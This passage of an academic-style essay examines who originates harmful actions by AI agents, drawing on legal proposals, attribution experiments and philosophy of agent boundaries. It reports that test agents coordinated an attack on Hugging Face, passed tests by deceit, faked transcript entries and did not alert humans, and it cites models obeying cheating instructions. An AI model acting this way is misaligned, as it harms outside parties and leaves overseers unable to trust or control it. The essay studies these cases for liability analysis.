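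This coordinator comes closest to the orchestrator in the invoice case, but it did not command the attack on Hugging Face. It sent some assignments connected with the attack, did not find what it was looking for and seemed to stop looking. Other agents did most of the coordinating.

The coordinator also had agents recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. One recruit agreed, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit hesitated, reasoned that fairness and the benefit to the group favoured going ahead, and apparently did so.

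The recruit was not an innocent agent, because it knew what would be lost by running the experiment, and the other agent did not threaten it. The exchange looks more like Stringer's conversation with Omar, in which one party gives reasons and the other decides. Another agent had planned its own risky experiment but called it off minutes before the end because it thought the risk to its task was too high. So agents on the board could refuse, though few seem to have.

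A few agents refused on ethical grounds. One recognised the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and did not take part. Another, which had gained access to an email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A fellow agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name, the objecting agent was the one that had found the way into Hugging Face.

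That email would have been an attempt to act through a person. Its rejection also shows that the agents could give each other an effective veto. They had conventions for claiming, pausing and stopping jobs, which worked in some cases and failed in others. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when none came.

### Who could have stopped the attack

OpenAI could specify how the agents should behave, and it instructed them to solve each task only in the intended way. It could also have stopped the tests. But it lacked the ability to notice in time what was happening, or at least to understand what it had noticed.

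According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a security test that were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this more harshly, as a failure to act on several warnings.

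Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack by shutting out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI, which ran the agents, didn't connect the attack with them until 20 July, and then stopped the tests.

The agents could have alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered doing so, but none that did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it.

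All these findings depend on imperfect records. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and caught them making mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where noted. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, mostly in small and obvious tests.

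### Sorting cases by how person and system interacted

Two legal proposals from 2026 try to assign liability in cases like these without treating the AI system as a person. Yao's proposal starts from Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people fit their plans to one another, respond to each other and know that they are doing so. Users often behave as if AI systems shared plans with them, though Yao does not think the systems really do. Harm can occur when the system's actions diverge from the plan the user had in mind.

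Yao sorts interactions into three kinds. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary rules for defective products apply. In joint planning, either the person sets the goal and the system chooses the means, or the system makes recommendations and the person carries them out. In drift, the system replaces the goal with another. To tell these apart, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

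1. Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
2. Does a series of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the system's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the system take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes, the case is joint planning, even if the system had no permission for the step. If the system pursued a new final aim that nobody had approved, the case is drift. The fourth question is used to determine whether the system should have asked first, and its answer doesn't change how the case is classified.

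Heyneman's sponsorship counts as joint planning because paying was a way to get into Davos. Yao compares his agent to an independent contractor. A client usually isn't liable for the methods such a contractor chooses. The New York lawyers resemble a professional who relies on a consultant. The professional must question bad advice, but a consultant who hides his uncertainty is also at fault. Drift is like what lawyers call a frolic, where an employee abandons the job for his own purposes and the employer is no longer liable.

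A contractor or an employee can pay for the harm they cause, but an AI system cannot, so Yao generally assigns its share of the liability to the developer or deployer. The developer may therefore be liable both when the system chooses a bad means and when it drifts. Under this scheme, the more of an action the system originated, the stronger the case against its developer.

The line between means and new goals is also less firm than the four questions suggest. Yao classifies the attack on Shambaugh as joint planning when the operator set up the agent, and as moving towards drift when the agent wrote the post. But the agent's instructions included both responding to activity on GitHub and blogging about it, so someone reading a log might be able to trace every step from the operator's goal to the attack.

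The Hugging Face case is even harder to classify. If the goal was to pass the test, attacking the company was an unauthorised means, but if the goal was to solve the task in the intended way, passing by deceit was already a new goal. The agents that gave up their own tasks to help others had clearly adopted a goal that OpenAI never set. The same incident could therefore involve both unauthorised means and new goals, depending on the agent and on how the court describes its task.

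Yao relies on complete and tamper-proof logs, and would hold gaps in them against whoever controlled the logging. That seems fair where a company kept poor records. It is also sensible where agents fake their own transcripts, since the company is better placed than the victim to prevent it. Yao would require systems to get confirmation before high-risk steps, but concedes that users may get used to approving them. That is a serious weakness, judging by how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

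### Inferring human fault from how a system works

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, look at the system instead of its conversation with the user. They imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several more AI systems, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue any of these systems. The user made a lawful, general request, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool, so each can use the system's independence as an excuse.

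Mukherjee and Chang would have courts use three observable features of a system as evidence about the people behind it: its pursuit of goals as evidence of their intent, its ability to predict results as evidence of their foresight, and its safety measures as evidence of the care its makers took. Courts would then use a graph of causal links between the people, companies and systems to help divide the blame. Mukherjee and Chang compare this with Roman law, under which a slave could do business but was not a legal person. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but for deals involving property the slave managed, he was liable only up to that property's value.

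The proposal fits the Hugging Face case better than Yao's does, because hardly any conversation with a user took place. OpenAI trained a model for persistence and ran it with safeguards switched off, which is evidence of what the company could have foreseen and how much care the test required. It is weaker evidence of intent. The agents pursued the attack persistently, but that is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it, because a system can persist towards an end that everyone who built it would have rejected. Of the three features, safety measures seem the most reliable guide, since people choose them directly.

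Neither proposal would let a company escape liability by showing that its system acted alone. Yao describes a California law that already prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence. Courts applying such rules can assign liability without deciding who originated the action.

### The recorded cases compared

| Case | Who started it | Who could steer or stop it | Who was replaceable | Who acted through whom |
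|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos sponsorship | Heyneman sought access, and the agent agreed to pay. Unknown: who proposed the sponsorship | Heyneman, by setting limits beforehand | Unknown: whether another agent would have agreed | Heyneman through the agent, which went beyond his request |
| Invented court cases | ChatGPT made up the cases, and the lawyers filed them | The lawyers, before and after filing | Unknown: whether another model would have invented cases | ChatGPT's text reached the court through the lawyers, but it had no apparent aim of its own |
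| Attack on Shambaugh | Probably the agent. Unknown: the effect of its character file and whether the operator suggested it | The operator, if he had been watching | Unknown: which model wrote the post and whether others would have | The operator through the agent, if he wanted posts of this kind |
| Hugging Face attack | Several agents, each with a different step. Unknown: how much came from training | OpenAI, had it understood the warnings; Hugging Face; other agents in part | The board's founder and probably its main coordinator. Unknown: whether another model would have done the same | Some agents through others, most of which also had their own reasons |

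Replaceability has the most unknowns because an ordinary record covers only what happened, while a swap test requires running the situation again. Rerunning the Davos case with a simulated businessman and 20 different agents would take fairly few resources. Rerunning the Hugging Face attack would take a large number of agents and the model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers cannot use it either.

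## Whom people pick out as the cause when AI is involved

People who read about the attack on Hugging Face or the sponsorship in Davos usually have an opinion about who was behind it, even if they know little about causal models or the law. Psychologists study such opinions by giving people short stories and asking them to choose or rate the causes of what happened.

### Orders from one person to another

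People generally treat a deliberate act as more of a cause than an accident or a physical event, much as Hart and Honoré supposed. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found in *Selecting explanations from causal chains* that people tend to pick the most recent event as the cause in a chain of physical events. But if an earlier event was a human action, they trace the outcome back to that action.

When both candidates are people, the one who acts later is more likely to be picked as the cause. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) described a company whose computer sends an empty email whenever two employees are logged in at once. When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 82% of participants said both had caused the email. When one logged in after the other, between 40% and 48% named only the later one, although nearly as many named both.

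People can also rate the person who carries out an order as more causally responsible than the person who gives it. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024), 90 British participants read about Adam, who instructs Ben to attack a woman, and she dies of her injuries. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave Ben 90 for causal responsibility and Adam 75. In a later experiment, Adam scored almost as high as Ben if Adam had wanted the woman dead (89 and 92), but not if he had only told Ben to rough her up (80 and 95).

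### An AI that robs a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave an AI system Ben's role. In their first study, 50 people read that a user, Henry Brown, asked an AI to "generate money quickly", and that the AI decided to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. They rated the AI 80 as a cause and Brown 42. Of their explanations, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to broken norms.

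The second study compared three versions of the story, each with just over 50 readers. In the first, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In the second, he asks only for money. In the third, he asks for nothing but mentions his political plans and his need for funds. The AI then concludes that money would give it influence and robs the bank for itself.

| What the AI chose | AI as cause | Brown as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Brown |
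|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado's text and tables sometimes differ by a point or two, and these are rounded averages from the tables.

Participants evidently cared whether the AI chose the means. Whether it chose the goal made no detectable difference, but a study of this size could have missed a difference of about ten points. The lack of a detectable difference is surprising if choosing one's own goal is a stronger form of initiation than choosing the means. Perhaps participants thought an AI that decides to rob a bank has already done enough to count as the cause.

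Brown's score of 48 in the third version is also strange, because he asked for nothing. Participants may have given him that score because the conversation with him triggered the AI's action. If so, a high score doesn't mean that they considered someone the originator, since a trigger can contribute to an action without originating it.

The first two versions differ in Brown's intentions as well as in who chose the means. He is a criminal in one and makes a harmless request in the other, which probably explains some of the fall in his score. This difference is less likely to explain the rise in the AI's score, because Ben's score hardly changed when Adam's intentions did. A better test would keep Brown malicious throughout. He could tell the AI to ruin the bank, and either specify the method or leave it to the AI.

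The wording may also have influenced participants. In the second version, they read that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision "autonomously", so those who gave the AI a high score may simply have believed the story.

### When the AI gives the order

In the third study, 160 people read the story with the roles reversed. The AI either orders Brown to hack the bank or tells him only to make money, and in both versions he carries out the hack. Carro and Lagnado compared the scores with those from the second study.

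| Role | Person's score as cause | AI's score as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack the bank | 82 | 56 |
| Hacks the bank on the other's orders | 84 | 62 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 51 | 27 |
| Decides to hack the bank and does so | 93 | 80 |

The person scored higher than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous. A person can refuse an order to rob a bank, so whoever gives the order has less influence over the result. If participants thought that an AI would just obey, they had reason to trace the hack back to Brown when he gave the order. This would fit the idea that the more options an intermediary has, the weaker the case that the principal performed the action.

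But the intermediary's freedom doesn't fully explain the scores. If it did, an AI that orders a person to commit a crime should score about as high as Adam, who also gave his orders to a person. Adam scored 75 and the AI 56, though the crimes differed. The ability to refuse an order also can't explain the last row, because nobody ordered the hack in either case. Some participants may have doubted that an AI really decides anything, or may have been thinking of the people who built it.

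The comparison has other weaknesses. The two studies had different participants, and those in the third study were about seven years older on average. Carro and Lagnado also acknowledge that they did not measure how much control participants thought each party had.

The invoice case combines both directions, because Dana instructs an AI system and the system instructs a freelancer. None of the five studies includes such a chain. Since people gave high scores to a person who carried out an order, they might rate the freelancer above both Dana and the system. They would probably be more lenient if they learned that he believed the threat.

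### Adding the developer and dividing the AI

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in tests that the AI could plan attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose it, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown was grocery shopping while the AI worked. The fifth study left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and a second component, which carried them out. About 80 people read each version.

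| Study | Party | Score if Brown ordered the hack | Score if the AI chose the hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Brown | 86 | 38 |
| Fourth | AI | 54 | 73 |
| Fourth | Developer | 78 | 82 |
| Fifth | Brown | 89 | 25 |
| Fifth | Language model | 52 | 69 |
| Fifth | Acting component | 57 | 78 |

The developer scored at least as high as the AI, despite doing nothing on the day of the hack. But the developer was careless in one version and reckless in the other. Without a version in which a careful developer tests the AI and finds no problem, we can't tell how much of the score came from the developer having built the AI and how much came from the misconduct.

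When the AI chose the hack, Brown scored 38 with the developer in the story and 25 with the AI divided in two, compared with 51 in the second study. Carro and Lagnado think that participants spread responsibility over more parties, although the scores didn't have to add up to 100. But in the second study Brown also says that he wanted the money for a political campaign, which the fourth and fifth studies omit. The first study omits it too, and he scored 42 there. Compared with that score, his score was only 4 points lower with the developer added, but 17 points lower with the AI divided.

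Dividing the AI into two components lowered the AI's own score from 80 to an average of about 74. Carro and Lagnado report the average as 69, but that is the score of the language model alone.

In the divided AI, participants gave the acting component a higher score than the language model that had chosen the hack. The difference was small and was statistically significant only when Brown had not ordered the hack. Participants seem to have preferred the party closest to the outcome, as Cheung and colleagues' participants did with Ben. Under the condition of initiation, one would expect the language model to score higher, since it came up with the plan.

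Participants' views on what would have happened without Brown bear on non-substitutability. When Brown ordered the hack in the second study, participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without him at 24 out of 100. In the fourth study they rated it at 59, perhaps because another user could have misused the dangerous AI. Yet his score as a cause was similar, at 82 in the second study and 86 in the fourth. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a party is less of a cause if the outcome would probably have happened anyway. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), who built on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, proposed that people also consider how important someone seemed before anyone acted. But Brown's bad intentions may be a simpler explanation for the similar scores.

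### Leaving the cheating to a machine

Brown either orders a crime or has no idea that one will happen. Many real users may be in between, hoping for a result without asking how the system will get it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people do when they can instruct a system in this way.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

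- Rules: they stated which number it should report for each possible roll.
- Examples: they chose one of three sets of past reports for it to learn from. One was honest, one included some cheating, and one consisted entirely of sixes.
- Goal: they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share was about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to use the program, gave very similar results among those who used it.

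The figure for the dial is less dramatic than it looks because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues instead compared the reported numbers, so the dial did lead to more cheating.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. A participant who turned the dial all the way to profit got a six for every roll. He had as much control over the result as if he had written the rule himself, but he never had to write "report a six when I roll a one". This explanation is plausible, though participants' answers to questions about their feelings showed no clear pattern that would support it.

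Whether the intermediary obeys also matters. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the person. But when told to cheat as much as possible, the models complied about 95% of the time, and in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, about 60% of the time. People complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two experiments, even though they earned more by following instructions.

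The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024. Cheating fell most when they added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message. Three of the four models still usually cheated in the die-roll task when the researchers added only a general reminder about honesty.

These results give some support to people who trace an AI's action back to whoever ordered it. If a machine obeys 95 of 100 orders to cheat and a person obeys 40, the order leads to cheating more reliably when a machine receives it. However, misreporting a die roll for a few cents is much less serious than robbing a bank, and newer models may refuse more often. So the same judgement could be reasonable for one model and mistaken for another.

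### What common judgement is evidence of

The word "originator" is useful only if its meaning is close to what people mean when they call an action someone's own. If most people trace a crime to the party that chose the means, anyone defending a theory that traces it to someone else has to explain why most people are wrong. Common judgement also matters in practice because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury.

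Still, asking about causes is not quite the same as asking about originators. Reuter and colleagues object to asking how much something contributed to an outcome, because gravity contributes to every plane crash, but we wouldn't normally say it caused one. They asked participants "Who caused it?" and let them name one person, both or neither. Carro and Lagnado's scales can show that people rated the AI above Brown, but not whether they would have named only the AI as the cause.

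Moral disapproval also affects what people call a cause. In some versions of Reuter and colleagues' story, Zoe logs in first and breaks a company rule meant to keep someone free to answer the telephone. The preference for the later person almost disappeared in these versions, even though the rule has nothing to do with the emails. The psychologist Mark Alicke theorizes that people who want to blame someone exaggerate how much that person caused. If he is right, the careless developer's high score may be partly a result of blame rather than a reason for it. The question remains unsettled. Livengood and Rose's survey of the research, *Experimental Philosophy and Causal Attribution*, lists blame as one of several proposed influences, along with unusual behaviour and knowledge of how things work.

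*Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) treats finding out what happened and choosing the most important cause as two separate problems. Carro and Lagnado's stories told participants who had decided what, so they faced only the second problem. In the attack on Shambaugh, nobody outside knows for certain whether the operator suggested the post, and a survey of the public could not settle that.

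Carro and Lagnado's results may not apply to other kinds of harm or to other countries. All five studies used a version of the same bank hack, and the participants were English speakers from Britain and the United States judging an imaginary case. In earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, but blamed a robot less than a person for the same farming decision. The paper also has some careless errors. For example, the group sizes in the second study add up to 162, although the researchers recruited only 159 people, and part of the fourth study's results is a copy of the fifth's.

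Surveys can show that people care whether an AI chose the means, but swap tests and records are better ways to find out whether a particular AI did. If people scored the AI lower than a person because they thought it could not refuse, testers can check whether it does refuse. If they would have scored it lower whatever it could do, we would need to ask whether they had noticed a real difference between people and machines or were merely prejudiced.

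## Which part of an AI system is the candidate agent

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated a language model and the component that carried out its plans as separate causes because the story presented them separately. A different story could have mentioned the computers, the memory files or the company that ran the system. Each of the four conditions concerns a party, so applying it requires first deciding what that party includes.

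In the invoice case, "the AI" that threatened the debtor could be any of six things:

- The model: the set of numbers that training produced, which all its users share.
- One instance: the running copy that wrote the script.
- The character: the assistant the model presents, with its apparent values and manner.
- The model with its scaffold: the model together with its tools, memory and loop.
- The group: the orchestrator and all its sub-agents.
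- The deploying company: the firm that runs the system and sells Dana access to it.

*This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) cites a similar list by Douglas and colleagues, which leaves out the company and adds the lineage, a series of related models. Even a scaffold can contain several candidates. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), a language model agent typically consists of a prompt that describes the agent, some context and a request for action. A developer who changes the description can therefore get a different agent from the same model and tools.

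### Three boundaries

Suppose that 19 of 20 other instances of the script-writing sub-agent would have written the threat, but that only one in 20 systems running on other models would have produced it. Suppose also that any other orchestrator would have passed the script on. The four conditions then give different results for three boundaries:

| Condition | Script-writing instance | Orchestrator instance | Whole group with its scaffold |
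|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Yes, it thought of the threat | No, it received the threat | Yes, the threat arose inside it |
| Control | Only while writing | Until the call | Until the call |
| Non-substitutability | No, most other instances would have done the same | No, another would have passed the script on | Yes, few other systems would have done the same |
| Acting at a distance | Doubtful, it did not choose the caller | Yes, through the freelancer | Yes, through the freelancer |

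Only the whole group meets all four conditions, but that is not enough reason to call it the originator, because a larger party can easily combine what its members have separately. If we count Dana as part of the group, it gains her power to cancel the job. If we also include the freelancer, the group makes the call itself instead of acting through another person. If we count the system as part of the deploying company, the company started the threat, although nobody who works there thought of it. We need some other reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another.

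### Models and instances

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask which part of a language model, if any, has a mind. Their answers matter here because, on the standard theory, an action comes from mental states, and those states have to belong to something.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the main candidates. The model seems too general, since it behaves very differently in different conversations. The hardware is no better, because one chip can process many conversations at once, while a single conversation may move between data centres. They find more promise in the instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the instance to an online shopping cart, which is real even though no single computer holds it.

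Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) quote his example of a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment in *What's it like to be a chat?* Even if every doctor received a full transcript of the earlier appointments, they wouldn't be the same doctor. Keeling and Street reply that two doctors have different memories and habits, whereas two running copies of the same model would respond to the transcript in the same way.

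Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the transcript links one moment to the next. A model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them when it produces later ones. By their count, when the model Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it has 64,000 such links to the first 100. Some of what a model stores resembles an intention. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude began the line, its internal values already represented "rabbit", and this guided the words that led up to it.

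If another model took over midway through that line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation probably contains a new mind whenever the model changes. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead identifies the conversation partner with the thread of memory that runs through the conversation. That thread can continue when the model changes.

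This disagreement affects how we identify the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because its operator switched between several models. If each model received the previous one's context, Chalmers could say that the agent whose code Shambaugh rejected also attacked him. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, one agent may have written the code and another the post attacking him.

### Characters

A character may seem a better candidate because it appears to have values, which a set of numbers does not. The character a developer assigns affects what a model writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) assigned 43 personas to language models and trained a simple program to identify the persona from the text. The program was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance.

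Loi points out that recognising a character in a text does not tell us what produced the text. People may call a text "so Claude" even if a human wrote it as a parody, just as another guitarist can play a solo in the style of David Gilmour. Loi leaves open whether people can recognise Claude's character without its name and favourite phrases. Even if they can, a character in this sense is closer to a style, which others can imitate, than to a writer.

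Beckmann and Butlin give characters a larger role because some characters have identifiable causes inside the model. After a conversation that had gradually led a model to present itself as a conscious being, they asked it "who are you?" ten times, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then moved the values it had stored for its own earlier replies about 15% towards its usual assistant character, leaving the text unchanged. When asked again, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a character persists partly because the instance uses its own earlier states.

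Beckmann and Butlin draw two further views from such evidence. One treats each stretch of a conversation with a single character as a separate mind. The other treats the mechanisms that produce a character as one mind, wherever that character appears. On the second view, the assistant that threatened Dana's debtor might be the same mind as the assistant helping a stranger with her homework. They admit that the two share no memories and may believe contradictory things. Treating them as one mind is a serious drawback for tracing an action, because the assistant helping with homework had no part in the threat.

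Keeling and Street think that the user and the model jointly create the character, much as players of Dungeons and Dragons bring characters to life together. This would make the character a poor candidate for the party that started something, because it would belong partly to the other party. The script-writing sub-agent exchanged text only with the orchestrator, so its character would belong partly to the orchestrator.

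A model's own view of where it ends is weak evidence of which part of the system is the agent, because its developers can train it to think something else. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes five models trained to think of themselves as their weights (the numbers set in training) together with their tools, access and memory. These models approved of being replaced by an identical system in 75–100% of their responses. For an unrelated system, the figure was 50% for one model and 0–9% for the others. Where a model thinks it ends clearly affects its choices.

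### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no fact about whether something is an agent until we have made certain choices. They call these choices a frame. Based on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, they require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, pursue a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. Each requirement needs a choice:

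- Boundary: we have to decide what belongs to the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or not, depending on what they are doing with it.
- Source of action: we have to decide which variables to include in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their test for agents depends on this.
- Goal: we have to decide which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
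- Adaptation: we have to decide which changes in behaviour count. A program with a fixed reply to each input adapts if any change of output counts, but not if its rule for choosing replies has to change.

Behaviour alone can't settle what a system's goal is. Any behaviour is consistent with the system valuing all outcomes equally, since every action would then be as good as any other. To rule out this description, we need a further principle, such as a preference for explanations that predict something.

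The script-writing sub-agent illustrates all four choices. We can choose whether to include the orchestrator and whether to include a variable for the developer's training. We can describe the sub-agent's goal as frightening the debtor, getting Dana paid or producing likely text. We can count it as adaptive because it adjusts to each debtor's details, or as fixed because its weights stay the same.

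### From several choices to an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but a choice is arbitrary only if no reason favours one option over another. Several options can be possible without being equally good. A mapmaker can draw London at any scale, but a map that shows the whole city as a dot is useless for finding a street.

Abel and colleagues seem to rely on such reasons. They write that it might be better not to treat a wall as the source of its own collapse when a wrecking ball hits it, whereas a bird is intuitively the source of its wingbeats. If every choice of variables were equally good, they would have no basis for this contrast. They also claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of an action in some cases, which doesn't show that they do so in every case.

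An answer can also depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks through a train at 5 kilometres an hour may be moving at 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are correct, and which one is relevant depends on the question. Other facts are the same in every frame. People on two trains may disagree about how fast each is moving, but they will agree on whether the trains collided. Similarly, in the invoice case, Dana did not ask for a threat and the search tool did not write one, wherever we draw the boundary round the AI.

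Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If one of them is, the choice is not arbitrary, so the argument establishes less than that word suggests. They are right that anyone making a claim about agency should state the frame. This matters more for AI systems than for birds, because an AI system can reasonably be bounded in several ways that give different answers.

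### The frame that predicts best

One principle for identifying the candidate agent comes from Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. We can predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its computer, from the program's design, or by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. We could draw the boundary of the candidate agent around whatever we can predict best this way.

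This principle usually counts against treating a model shared by many users as one agent. Suppose 1,000 people each use the same model to write a debt-collection script, and it writes threats for ten of them, all of whom told it to be firm. If we treat the model as a single agent that aims to be polite, we predict 990 scripts correctly but miss every threat. If we treat each instance as an agent whose aims depend on its instructions, we may also predict most of the threats.

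The principle is less useful for identical copies. If two instances have the same instructions and history, the same beliefs and goals predict what both will do. Once one instance's debtor answers and the other's doesn't, the instances have different information and we need a separate description for each.

Philosophers have used prediction to support several candidates. Beckmann and Butlin use it to argue for characters within instances, and they report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman used it to argue for instances. Keeling and Street use it to argue for characters that users help to create. They may all be right, because they want to predict different things. A description of one instance may best predict the next line of a script, while the company's policies may best predict how many debtors will hear threats next year. But if we ask why this debtor heard this threat, we can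 look for the description that best predicts when the threat would have been different. The choice of description then reasonably depends on the question rather than on taste.

### Borders set by causes

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) proposes using a system's own causal structure to find the agent's border. It uses Φ (phi), a quantity from integrated information theory, which was originally a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another. To calculate it, we disable the connections from one part of the system to the rest, measure how much this changes those constraints, and repeat for every way of dividing the system. Φ is the smallest of these changes. If some division changes nothing, Φ is 0 and the system is not a single whole. A set of elements has a border around it if adding or removing elements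 would lower Φ.

Albantakis and colleagues tried this on a block-catching agent like those of Juel and colleagues, with two sensors, three internal nodes and two motors. The internal nodes all affected one another, but signals went only from the sensors to the internal nodes and from there to the motors. If we include a sensor in the system, Φ is 0, because the other nodes have no connections to the sensor and a cut in that direction changes nothing. The motors are excluded for a similar reason. The border therefore runs around the three internal nodes, and the sensors and motors technically belong to the environment. Excluding the motors has a precedent in Aristotle, who also looked for the part of a self-mover that moves the rest.

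The measure also helps in choosing a level of description. Albantakis and colleagues built the three internal nodes out of 43 simple logic gates. Φ was 0.213 for the three nodes and 0.032 for the gates, so they regard the nodes as the more autonomous system.

Two identical copies that exchange no signals can't be one whole by this measure. The same applies to a model that serves many users in separate conversations. The orchestrator and its sub-agents send each other messages, so they might form a whole. A language model's computation of a single token runs in one direction, from input to output, and would score 0 by itself. A loop appears only when the output becomes part of the next input, so the whole might have to include the stored text.

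Nobody can calculate Φ for such a system. Even for their small agent, Albantakis and colleagues couldn't check every set of gates, and they acknowledged that a smaller set might have a higher Φ. Abel and colleagues could also point out that someone still has to choose the variables and pick Φ over other measures.

A more basic difficulty is that Φ depends on a system's wiring, not on what it does. Engineers can replace a network that contains loops with a larger, loop-free one that gives the same output for every input over any fixed number of steps. The replacement would have a Φ of 0. If it negotiated with the same debtors and changed its position in response to the same arguments, it would be strange to say that only the original could be a party to the negotiation.

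### A profile instead of a verdict

Perhaps the mistake is to expect a yes-or-no answer. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain states and maintains them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy: it starts its own behaviour and relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy: it affects the world without somebody else's help.
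- Planning: it makes decisions that build on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, and can reflect on them and revise them.

Dung considers a minimal degree of goal-directedness necessary for agency. He judges this by Dennett's standard, so a chess program has goals but a pocket calculator doesn't. On his account, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension of agency and higher on at least one. A bacterium scores higher than Dana's orchestrator on autonomy, because it needs no prompt, but the orchestrator scores higher on planning, so neither has more agency overall.

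A profile is more informative than a verdict, but someone must first choose which system to profile. The script-writing sub-agent barely plans and the whole group plans a good deal, but that difference doesn't determine which of them to assess. The choice of dimensions is also open to dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four, including generality, and *Agency from a causal perspective* discusses eight.

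Dung's efficacy dimension fits badly with acting at a distance. When the orchestrator supplies a script and a freelancer makes the call, the orchestrator counts as less efficacious because a person carries out the decisive step. But a general who wins a battle from his tent is no less of an agent than a soldier who fires a rifle, and getting someone else to make a call you can't make yourself seems to extend your agency.

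### Agency as something people ascribe

Tollon (2023), in *Artificial Systems*, thinks that we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that when we ascribe it we are interested in whether someone is responsible for their actions. This would explain why a court can deal with a false threat without deciding whether an instance survives a change of model. The court needs to know who should answer for the threat, and it can draw the agent's boundary on that basis.

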